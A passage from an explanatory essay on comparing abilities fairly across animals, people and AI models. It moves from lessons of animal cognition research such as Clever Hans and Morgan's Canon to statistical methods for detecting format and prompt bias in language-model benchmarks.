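Adapting the test to each species avoids some of these problems but makes the scores harder to compare. It may also remove the difficulty the test was meant to measure, as probably happened when researchers refilled a plate for the orang-utans in the cleaner wrasse study. Some adaptations are much safer than others, so Bastos and Taylor seem too pessimistic in considering identical and adapted tests equally problematic. Kamil and colleagues rewarded scrub jays and Mexican jays with mealworms and the other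 two species with pine seeds, but all the birds had to remember the same kind of information. It is riskier to change the rule the animal must learn or the consequences of a wrong choice.

Bastos and Taylor recommend a baseline test, a simpler task that requires everything except the ability in question. If an animal passes the baseline and fails the main test, a lack of that ability becomes a more likely explanation. This only works if the baseline includes the other features of the main test that could cause failure. Bastos and Taylor argue that many mammals understand the procedure in hidden-object tests, since they succeed when they can see where the food goes. But a moving container misleads dogs even when the food is visible, and a baseline without one would not reveal this.

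Researchers also need enough trials to distinguish failure from bad luck. Bastos and Taylor suggest using Bayesian statistics, which compare how well different hypotheses predict the data. Suppose an animal with the ability would choose correctly 80% of the time and one without it 50%. If an animal gets 2 of 4 trials right, the result is (0.25/0.16)² ≈ 2.4 times as likely without the ability as with it. If it gets 10 of 20 right, the ratio is (0.25/0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 87. The second result is good evidence that the animal was guessing, but researchers can't tell from it why the animal was guessing.

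### Clever Hans and other false successes

The best-known false success in animal psychology is Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans seemed able to do arithmetic and read a clock, even when his trainer was away. An official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

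The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping. Questioners made these changes involuntarily, and Pfungst couldn't fully suppress his own.

Pfungst would think of a simpler explanation for the success, remove the cue it depended on, and test again. Each control rules out only the explanation it targets. Sending the trainer away ruled out secret signals from the trainer, but not involuntary ones from everyone else.

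A control experiment can also introduce a new obstacle. In a 2007 study described by Mitchell, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and almost all then reached for the helper. Another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they changed which scenes included bouncing, the infants' preference changed accordingly. The original study's first author replied that the new scenes may have made the climber's goal harder to recognise. A 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

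### Transfer to new materials

An animal can also succeed by memorising the answers, so researchers test whether it can apply what it learned to new materials. In the matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and must choose the same shape from two options beside it. With only two shapes, there are four possible displays, and the animal could memorise the right response to each. An animal that has learned to choose whatever matches should also do well with new stimuli. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe infant chimpanzees that took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct and stayed at that level in their first 24 trials with new stimuli.

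The new stimuli have to be new from the animal's point of view. Pigeons trained with red and green did reasonably well with yellow and blue, but they tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green. It is also unclear how quickly an animal must adapt. If it needed 500 trials to learn the first version and 50 to learn the new one, most researchers would probably accept that it had learned to match, but they might disagree if it needed 100 for the new one.

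In many early studies, pigeons failed to transfer, which suggested that they could only memorise. Researchers later made the birds peck the sample several times before the options appeared. Those that had to peck 10 or 20 times transferred well, while those that pecked once or not at all didn't. In another study, 20 pecks weren't enough until the researchers also trained the birds with three stimuli instead of two, which raised the number of possible displays from 4 to 12. Under these conditions, the pigeons transferred about as well as monkeys. The transfer test had kept researchers from crediting pigeons with an ability too soon, but they also needed to vary the conditions before concluding that pigeons lacked it.

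Even success on a new problem may have a simple explanation. Suppose an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. If it then chooses B over D, it may have worked out the whole order, though Colombo and Scarf describe a model in which it can make this choice without knowing the order. A third of the time it treats the new pair as B and C, and chooses B. Another third of the time it treats the pair as C and D, and avoids D. Otherwise it guesses. It therefore chooses B 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 of the time, or about 83%, which is close to many animals' actual scores.

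### Morgan's Canon

In the 1890s, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not attribute behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it. This rule, now called Morgan's Canon, is still part of the field's standard training. *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology* (Abramson, 2023) teaches it alongside systematic variation.

In *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, Scotto (2024) objects that researchers apply the rule only to animals and measure them against an idealised picture of human thinking. They have often treated wrongly crediting an animal with a human ability as a worse mistake than wrongly denying it one. The choice between B and D illustrates this problem. Colombo and Scarf report that animals do about as well on it as children aged four to six. If the simple model explains the animals' choices, it may explain the children's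 too, and a researcher who considers it only for pigeons will infer a difference between pigeons and children that isn't in the scores.

Morgan's Canon gives researchers a good reason to test simple explanations. It becomes a bias when they reject an ability merely because a simple explanation is conceivable, since one nearly always is. Macphail's null hypothesis has the opposite weakness, because researchers can nearly always attribute a failure to some hidden obstacle. Experiments can't always show which explanation is right. Colombo and Scarf mention associative and cognitive models that are mathematically the same, so only a preference for simplicity could decide between them.

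### Differences in kind and in degree

Researchers on both sides of the debate about Macphail's null hypothesis accept that failure on one task doesn't show that a species lacks an ability. Bastos and Taylor reject the hypothesis but consider this warning as relevant as ever. They also agree with Colombo and Scarf that researchers should study how animals solve a problem, including their typical errors and reaction times, not just whether they do.

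Researchers disagree about how much species differ. Bastos and Taylor see clear differences in degree and consider the evidence on differences in kind inconclusive. Colombo and Scarf find no differences in kind among nonhuman vertebrates, but they think species differ in how much help they need from the task's design. Monkeys transferred the matching rule after training with two stimuli and a single response to the sample, while pigeons needed three stimuli and 20 pecks. Colombo and Scarf argue that this flexibility is the main difference in intelligence between species.

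But the number of adjustments a species needs also depends on which task the researchers start with. If that task suits monkeys, pigeons will need more adjustments, even if they are no less flexible in general. The cleaner wrasse needed none in a task based on their feeding habits, while the capuchins needed several. To measure flexibility fairly, researchers would have to start with tasks designed around different species and count the adjustments the other species need for each task.

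## Applying the lessons of animal research to AI

Since about 2020, several psychologists and philosophers have urged AI researchers to adopt the precautions used in animal research. They argue that a poor score can reflect the task as well as the machine, and some experiments support them. But this argument could excuse almost any failure, which was also the main problem with Macphail's null hypothesis.

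### Species-fair comparisons

Infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that objects fall. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should look for similar obstacles in machines before concluding that a machine lacks an ability. The paper makes three proposals, and its main examples are image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures.

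One proposal is to give machines human limitations. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel it, but a classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, while the human eye loses fine detail. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers. To make these classifiers call a cat a dog, the changes had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the altered picture briefly called it a dog too. Firestone accepts that this difference in vision may not explain every such error. Voudouris and colleagues instead compare these errors to Clever Hans, because classifiers often rely on superficial textures and patterns, though both explanations could be partly right.

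Researchers can also test people under the same constraints as machines. Some classifiers, which have to choose a label from a fixed list, label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". No person would do this unprompted, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the classifier more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, since agreement above chance can still leave a lot of disagreement.

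The third proposal is to fit the task to each subject, even if that means using different materials. People can recognise an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch shrinks slightly further. Classifiers' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. This seemed to reveal a fundamental difference, but the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed too. People and classifiers still relied on different parts of the picture, but that is a smaller difference than the original study claimed.

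Firestone's approach can also provide evidence that a machine lacks an ability. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Blurry vision can't explain this gap, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks, so the format doesn't suit only humans. Firestone concludes that these networks probably differ deeply from people, though another test might still reveal the ability.

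### An inflated picture of people

A comparison can also be unfair because researchers overestimate how well humans perform. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias *anthropofabulation* when it is combined with a human-centred definition of the ability.

One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people. The standard training set for image classifiers has 14 million pictures, while a child seems to learn what a toy looks like from one encounter. But human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images per second, so ten minutes with the toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner suggests counting the encounter as tens of thousands of examples.

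This is a good objection to counting the encounter as one example, but it doesn't show that children and networks need similar amounts of data. Successive views of a toy are nearly identical, and Buckner acknowledges that it's hard to decide which features of human learning should count.

Buckner also warns against words such as "real" and "genuine" in claims about what machines lack. Some critics call learning "real" only if the learner can justify what it has learned with formal definitions. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. Critics can also tighten their definition of "real learning" whenever a machine meets it.

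Published human baselines can also exaggerate what people can do. ARC Prize reports a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, far above the average tester's estimated score.

### Two ways to underestimate a language model

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two biases in research on language models. One of them, *auxiliary oversight*, is overlooking the possibility that a model failed for some reason other than a lack of ability. The paper identifies two possible reasons besides auxiliary demands.

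A model may not have enough computation to solve a problem. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. Given that someone needed larger jars, it had to decide whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. It preferred "jars" after a few rounds of refinement, but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

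Two processes inside a model can also interfere with each other. Researchers trained a small model on modular addition, which works like a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The model developed a general method, but for a while memorised answers still spoiled its results on new sums.

The other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a successful method because humans use a different one. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers should judge a method by whether it is robust and general. By this standard, they can still reject ConceptARC rules that depend on the numbers assigned to colours, since a different numbering would change the answers.

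### Task demands and model size

Young children often fail tests because of demands that adults hardly notice. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) investigated whether smaller models have a similar disadvantage. They tested four abilities in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability.

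| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Smaller gap in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing digit patterns | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Solving trick problems | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and a tempting wrong one | Not significantly |
| Predicting a text's last word | Respond to a question about the next word | Read the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
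| Judging grammar | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

Here p is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if model size made no difference to the gap. The grammar result only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, where a is accuracy:

gap = ln(a_easy / (1 − a_easy)) − ln(a_hard / (1 − a_hard))

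Measuring the gap between the easier and harder evaluation methods in log odds prevents it from shrinking merely because large models score close to 100%. Suppose a small model scores 80% with the easier method and 60% with the harder one, while a large model scores 95% and 90%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5, but in log odds it falls only from 0.98 to 0.75. For word prediction, Hu and Frank compared log probabilities instead.

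They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training. The less demanding methods revealed earlier in training that the model could complete digit patterns and predict words. Researchers using only the more demanding methods would have concluded that these abilities appeared later.

It's less clear that choosing between listed answers is a better test than writing one. In the answer-matching study by Chandak and colleagues, most multiple-choice grading errors gave a model credit for problems it couldn't solve. Hu and Frank's trick problems may have the same flaw. One problem says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is tempting. A model passed if it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3, even if it gave some other answer a far higher probability than either. Small models did this, so their passes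 are poor evidence of hidden reasoning.

All 13 models date from early 2024 or before, and none was trained as a chat assistant. The trend suggests that current large models should have little trouble with simple grammar questions, although these experiments can't confirm it. Newer models still fail because of harder auxiliary demands. For example, o3 has trouble with ConceptARC images, and GPT-6 Astra scores low on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness.

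### Judging grammar by question or by probability

Researchers have disagreed about whether language models know grammar, partly because they measured it differently. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) reported that models judged sentences poorly, changed their answers and tended to say yes. They asked, "Is this sentence grammatically correct?" (ICREA, *Artificial Intelligence applications do not understand the limits of grammar like humans*). They compared 80 people with two versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*). The people did better, especially at recognising ungrammatical sentences.

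A bias toward answering "yes" can hide a model's abilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for a grammatical sentence and 70% for an ungrammatical one. If software takes the likelier answer, it records "yes" for both and only half the answers are right, even though the model's probabilities distinguish between the sentences.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues avoided this problem by using minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. One example is "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), models tested this way scored at or near 100% on most of the phenomena Dentella and colleagues had tested.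 The exception was centre embedding, as in "The cat the dog chased ran", where people were also close to chance.

The new method replaced the question with probabilities and added a second sentence for comparison. Hu and Frank's experiment helps separate the effects of these two changes because it used sentence pairs for both methods. When asked which sentence was better, the Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance. A second sentence was therefore not enough for these models, and the question itself was probably an obstacle.

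Hu and colleagues' method seems better for finding out what a model has learned about grammar. But a person who asks a chatbot to check an essay needs a correct answer, so Dentella and colleagues' results are more relevant to that use. The people in Dentella and colleagues' study also had to judge sentences directly, so comparing the people's scores with the models' scores on sentence pairs would favor the models.

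Researchers can test a model with more than one type of question. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) tested ChatGPT on 148 grammatical phenomena in three ways. The model rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, and chose the better of two sentences.

### Giving models the instructions people had

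People in an experiment usually get an explanation and some practice, while a model may get only the test items. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case involving nested sentences, such as "The keys that the guard beside the doors carries are old". To get the verbs right, a reader has to connect "carries" with "guard" and "are" with "keys". In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind.

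But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models hadn't. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples in 2024, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had faced.

The models may have learned some grammar from the examples, as well as how to do the task. The people may have done the same in their training, so the new comparison is fairer, even if it doesn't show what either group could do without help.

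### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw five principles from animal research. Researchers should test rival explanations, vary the materials, study the types of failure, distinguish behaviour from the mechanism behind it, and adapt the task to the subject. They apply these principles to *transitive inference*, working out that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C.

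GPT-4o was tested on increasingly abstract tasks. In the middle three rows of the table, the prompt gave the order of seven items by comparing each with the next, and ended with a question about any two of them.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short letter problems, such as A and C | 100% |
| Animals ranked from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals ranked in reverse | 78% |
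| Words learned by trial and error | 40% |

The reversed ranking contradicted what the model had learned about animals. This conflict may have caused its errors on that ranking, rather than trouble with transitive inference, especially since it did better with random strings.

The last task copied a standard animal experiment. The researchers gave seven unrelated words a hidden order. On each trial, GPT-4o saw two words that were adjacent in this order, chose one and learned whether it was correct. It had 60 trials and mastered the pairs within 3 to 5. The researchers then tested it on new pairs, such as the second and sixth words, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences.

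This conclusion goes too far, because the feedback didn't logically imply an order. For example, in rock paper scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. Animals that pass may not be reasoning about an order either, and Allen (2006) describes a dispute over whether associative conditioning explains their success. Even pigeons of the same species use different strategies, according to Drake University's *relational learning*. GPT-4o may therefore lack a habit that animals acquire through rewards but still be able to reason about an order when it knows there is one. To check this, researchers could repeat the experiment but tell the model that the words have a single order.

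*CheeseBench* (2026) applies animal methods more broadly, giving language models tasks based on published rodent experiments, with no task-specific instructions and only a numerical reward as feedback. This puts a model in a position similar to a rat's, but it also removes most of the help that language could provide. Firestone criticised an earlier project, the Animal-AI Olympics, for staying as close as possible to the animal tests, because this makes differences in success hard to interpret. The same objection seems to apply to CheeseBench.

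Mitchell's six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* mostly overlap with the five from Rane and colleagues. Mitchell also distinguishes performance from competence, asks researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, and calls for more replications and negative results.

One of Mitchell's examples shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. If "abc" changes to "abd", how should "pqrs" change? Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter-string problems like this one, but with a shuffled alphabet or with symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lack a general ability to make analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new problems require counting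 positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly without tools.

### Real and false excuses

Researchers can test the counting explanation. If it's right, the models should do badly when they only have to count positions in the new alphabet, and they should do much better on the analogies when the prompt numbers each letter. If they still fail with numbered letters, counting isn't the main problem. Letting them run code would be a less informative test, since a program could also solve other parts of the problem.

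Such tests best answer the objection that people can blame any failure on the task. A researcher who blames the task should name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. Nobody can rule out every obstacle, as Bitterman's systematic variation showed. But if a model keeps failing after researchers have removed the plausible ones, as in the experiments with matching shapes, a lack of ability becomes the better explanation. An obstacle may also explain only part of a failure. For example, the way a tokenizer splits numbers accounts for only some of the mistakes in long sums.

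Another objection is that help in the prompt may supply the missing ability. The extreme case is the ARC-AGI-3 harness that replays human moves, which reveals nothing about the model. To check whether examples in a prompt supply the ability, researchers could compare relevant examples with others that have the same layout but involve a different skill. If both kinds help equally, the model probably just needed to learn the format. If only the relevant examples help, the model may have learned the skill from them, and researchers should then test it on harder problems than any in the prompt. Lampinen's results with deeply nested sentences are encouraging, provided that the examples in the prompt were simpler than the test sentences.

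Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the model for a mechanism that can do the task. This could show that the model has an ability even when something else suppresses it. But they warn that researchers can find a mechanism that contributes little to the model's behaviour. The evidence would be more convincing if switching the mechanism off also made the model fail at easier versions of the task.

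Finally, users may reasonably care only about performance. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue in *Just aware enough* that evaluations of how artificial systems use information should predict performance on particular tasks but also generalise to abilities, so that researchers can compare different systems. An ability that a system has but doesn't show matters most when someone can remove the obstacle to showing it. A customer whose chatbot misjudges grammar gains nothing from knowledge that shows only in its probabilities, but a developer could build a grammar checker that reads those probabilities. Evaluators testing for dangerous skills should remove any obstacle that a determined user could remove.

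## How to detect and measure format bias

To measure format bias, an evaluator gives every model the same items in every format (a *crossed design*) and checks whether some models' scores change more than others'. The evaluator also has to separate the bias from differences in ability, format effects that all the models share, and chance.

### Choosing the formats

The evaluator first lists formats that don't change the ability being tested. Suppose a benchmark tests whether models can plan a journey from a train timetable. The timetable can be plain text, JSON, a markdown table or an image, because all four list the same trains. Adding lettered answer options would change the ability being tested, because a model could then find the right train by elimination.

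Including one unsuitable format can make prompt differences the main source of uncertainty in a benchmark score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested three models on MMLU questions with five prompts. One prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it were incomplete. Messing excluded that prompt, and differences between the other four accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Including it and counting the incomplete replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

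Messing treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring the same. An evaluator who suspects that the answer format causes bias can still test for this, but should vary the format separately from the wording.

Every model then answers the same items in every format, because otherwise a hard set of questions could be mistaken for a hard format. The evaluator also repeats at least some of the runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three runs because a single run isn't enough to measure noise.

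### Three models and four formats

The evaluator can split each score into five parts:

score = overall mean + model + format + model-by-format + error

The model term is the difference between a model's average and the overall mean. The format term is the same difference for a format, and it measures the effect that the models share. The model-by-format term, or *interaction*, is how much better or worse a model does in a format than those two averages predict, and this is the format bias. Brittlebench splits the variance for one model at a time, so it can't measure the interaction. The error term is chance variation.

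Here are invented scores for three models on 1,000 timetable questions:

| | Plain text | JSON | Table | Image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 79% | 81% | 82% | 62% | 76% |
| Model Y | 88% | 73% | 75% | 52% | 72% |
| Model Z | 73% | 68% | 71% | 72% | 71% |
| Average | 80% | 74% | 76% | 62% | 73% |

Model Y's average is 1 point below the overall mean, and the plain-text average is 7 points above it. Without bias or error, Y would score 73 − 1 + 7 = 79% on plain text. It scores 88%, so its interaction term is +9. The same calculation gives the other terms:

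| | Plain text | JSON | Table | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | −4 | +4 | +3 | −3 |
| Model Y | +9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Model Z | −5 | −4 | −3 | +12 |

Each row and column adds up to zero because the terms are relative to the averages. Z does about as well with images as with plain text, so its +12 means that it avoids the large losses of the other two, not that images make the questions easier for it.

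The ranking also changes. Y wins on plain text, X on JSON and tables, and Z on images.

To check whether chance could explain a change, the evaluator needs the standard error of each score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. On plain text, Y leads X by 9 points. The standard error of that lead is √((0.79 × 0.21 + 0.88 × 0.12)/1,000), or about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of 3.2 points. On images, X leads Y by 10 points, with a margin of 4.3. Both leads are well outside their margins, so chance is unlikely to explain the change in ranking. The bias between the two formats is the sum of the leads, 19 points, with a margin of 5.4.

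With only 100 questions, the margins of error would be about 10 points for the first lead, 14 for the second and 17 for the bias. The evaluator could still conclude that changing the format hurts Y more than X, but not that it reverses their ranking.

These margins treat the scores as independent, but the models answer the same questions, so the true margins are usually smaller. The evaluator can calculate them from the question-by-question results. But three pairs of models and six pairs of formats allow 18 comparisons, and about one of these would fall outside its 95% margin by chance even without any bias.

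When one model scores close to 100%, comparing log odds, as Hu and Frank did, is safer than comparing percentage points. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether a ranking reverses.

### Why more questions may not help

The margins above account for the 1,000 questions being only a sample of possible timetable questions. NIST's *New Report* calls performance on the exact test questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider set of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

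The same distinction applies to formats. X scores 4 points higher than Y on average, but the differences in the four formats are −9, +8, +7 and +10 points. If these are the only formats that matter, X is better on average. If they are a random sample of the many ways to present a timetable, the differences vary so much that the 95% margin of error on their average is about 14 points, and Y could be the better model. Adding more questions would hardly shrink this margin, because most of the variation is between formats.

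In Messing's formula, the variance due to items is divided by the number of items, and the variance due to prompts by the number of prompts. A test with one prompt therefore keeps all of its prompt error, however many items it has. Messing demonstrated this by having language models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 pairs, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. This was less often than with 100 pairs, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and prompt.

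For agents, Messing treats a change of harness as a change of prompt. He reanalysed 17 models in six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so two equally good models could easily differ by up to 1.96 × √2 × 3.5 ≈ 10 points in a single harness. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing included the variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The order of neighbours on that leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of which model is better, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good.

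### Which items favor which models

A crossed design shows that a format favors a model, but not which items are responsible. Exam researchers look for such items with *differential item functioning* (DIF), which tests whether equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) gives the example of a mathematics question that requires advanced reading, which puts second-language speakers at a disadvantage compared with others who are equally good at mathematics.

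The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands by ability, often using their scores on the other items, and compares the groups within each band. Suppose 40 models from each of two families answer one question:

| Ability band | Family 1 right | Family 1 wrong | Family 2 right | Family 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Upper | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

For each band, let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong answers in Family 1, c and d the same for Family 2, and n the total. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio adds up the bands:

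ratio = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n) = (3.75 + 2.25) / (1.25 + 0.75) = 3

The odds of a right answer are therefore three times as high for Family 1 as for models of similar ability in Family 2. ETS, a large American testing organisation, classifies a ratio below 1.5 as negligible, 1.5 to 2 as moderate, and 2 or more as large in its guidelines. If the ratio is below 1, the evaluator first takes its inverse.

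The method needs many test-takers. With only three models, most bands would contain models from just one group, so both products would be zero and those bands would provide no information.

Zeinfeld and colleagues had only six chatbots to compare with students, so they ran each one 20 times to create 120 artificial students. Runs of the same chatbot share most of its strengths and weaknesses, so 20 runs provide much less information than 20 different models. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 questions on a chemistry test. When so many questions favor one group, the score on the remaining questions is also a doubtful measure of ability.

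A more elaborate approach, item response theory, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. It still needs many models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and found that traditional estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable results when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed.

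Public collections of results from open-weight models are large enough for differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used results from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. They split the models in half by publisher. They used one half to find the items with the least DIF between model families such as Qwen and Llama, then scored the other half on only those items, weighted to preserve the benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty.

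Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs that had been within one point of each other changed order. Random selections of the same number of items typically reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the low-DIF items reversed no more pairs than random selections did.

This doesn't make the low-DIF selection a fairer test. Zheng and Yang warn that their adjustment may not remove every real difference in ability between families. The same problem arises in school tests. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) analysed 42,180 state test questions and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics the tests were supposed to cover. A flagged item therefore needs inspection but isn't necessarily biased.

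Evaluators can apply DIF to formats by comparing versions of an item instead of families of models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this with translations in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using just over 100 models. Because some languages are harder for models overall, they put each language on the same scale as English using *anchor items*, the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then looked for other items that had become unusually hard or easy, and traced much of the instability across languages to particular items. Some of these could be bad translations, which change the question as well as its format.

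An evaluator could also use differential item functioning (DIF) to compare text and image versions of questions, but it would miss a format effect that made every question harder by the same amount. The anchor questions would become harder along with the rest, so no question would stand out. Matching models by their scores on an image test would also hide a disadvantage that affected every question equally. DIF can therefore help explain a format bias that a crossed design has found, but it can't replace the crossed design.

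### Testing fewer combinations

A fully crossed design quickly requires a large number of answers. Three runs of the timetable test would require 3 × 4 × 1,000 × 3 = 36,000 answers, and testing 100 formats instead of four would require 900,000.

Researchers can avoid some of this cost by reusing published results. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues) provides more than 250 million answers from five small open-weight models to 7,800 questions from 78 datasets. It varies the option labels (6 choices), the separators (7), the order of the options (6), the wording of the instructions (13) and the number of solved examples (2), which gives 6,552 versions of each question. The project took about 5,000 hours on A100 chips, which would cost over $25,000 on a commercial cloud service.

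The DOVE data show clear signs of format bias. For example, OLMoE did best with Greek letters as option labels, while Mistral did better with two other kinds. OLMoE's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%, but this result is harder to interpret because some versions always put the right answer first, and a model that nearly always chose the first option would score almost 100% on those. Habba and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so evaluators can use DOVE to develop methods but not to estimate the bias in a leading model.

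*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that reduces the number of answers needed to measure how a model's score varies across prompt templates. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing one model with 100 templates would take 1.4 million answers. PromptEval can estimate the distribution of the model's scores from about 28,000 answers, as many as two ordinary runs produce. Each template gets about 280 questions, and each question appears in about two templates.

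The method then fits a formula for the probability of a right answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ describes how well the model does with a template, and β is the question's difficulty. PromptEval uses the formula to predict the missing answers, then scores each template using the real and predicted answers together. More advanced versions also use features of the templates, such as colons or line breaks, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

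The estimates are good near the middle of the distribution, but those for the best and worst templates need more data. The formula also assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount in log odds, so it can miss a template that causes trouble only with certain questions. PromptEval analyses one model at a time, so to find format bias, an evaluator has to apply it to each model with the same templates and compare the results.

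Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open-weight models with all 100 templates. Llama 3 70B Instruct had the best overall MMLU score with every template. Within individual subjects, however, most models scored around 10 points higher on average with their best template than with their worst, and the best templates weren't consistently the same across models. A stable overall ranking can therefore hide bias in the subject a user cares about.

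A small pilot can show where to spend the remaining budget. In Messing's MMLU test, questions caused most of the uncertainty, so it made sense to add questions first and then prompts. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls. Repeated runs are useful for measuring noise in a pilot, but may be an inefficient use of calls in the main test.

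Agent tests may have too few tasks for these methods, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) address this in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute that uses models in which estimates for related groups inform each other. They recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and its models can include the effects of prompts and harnesses. With so little data, such a model will usually pull unusual results towards the average, which reduces false alarms but could also hide a real format bias.

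### Which score to report

The timetable example has a different winner depending on how the evaluator summarises the results:

| Reported score | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Winner | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
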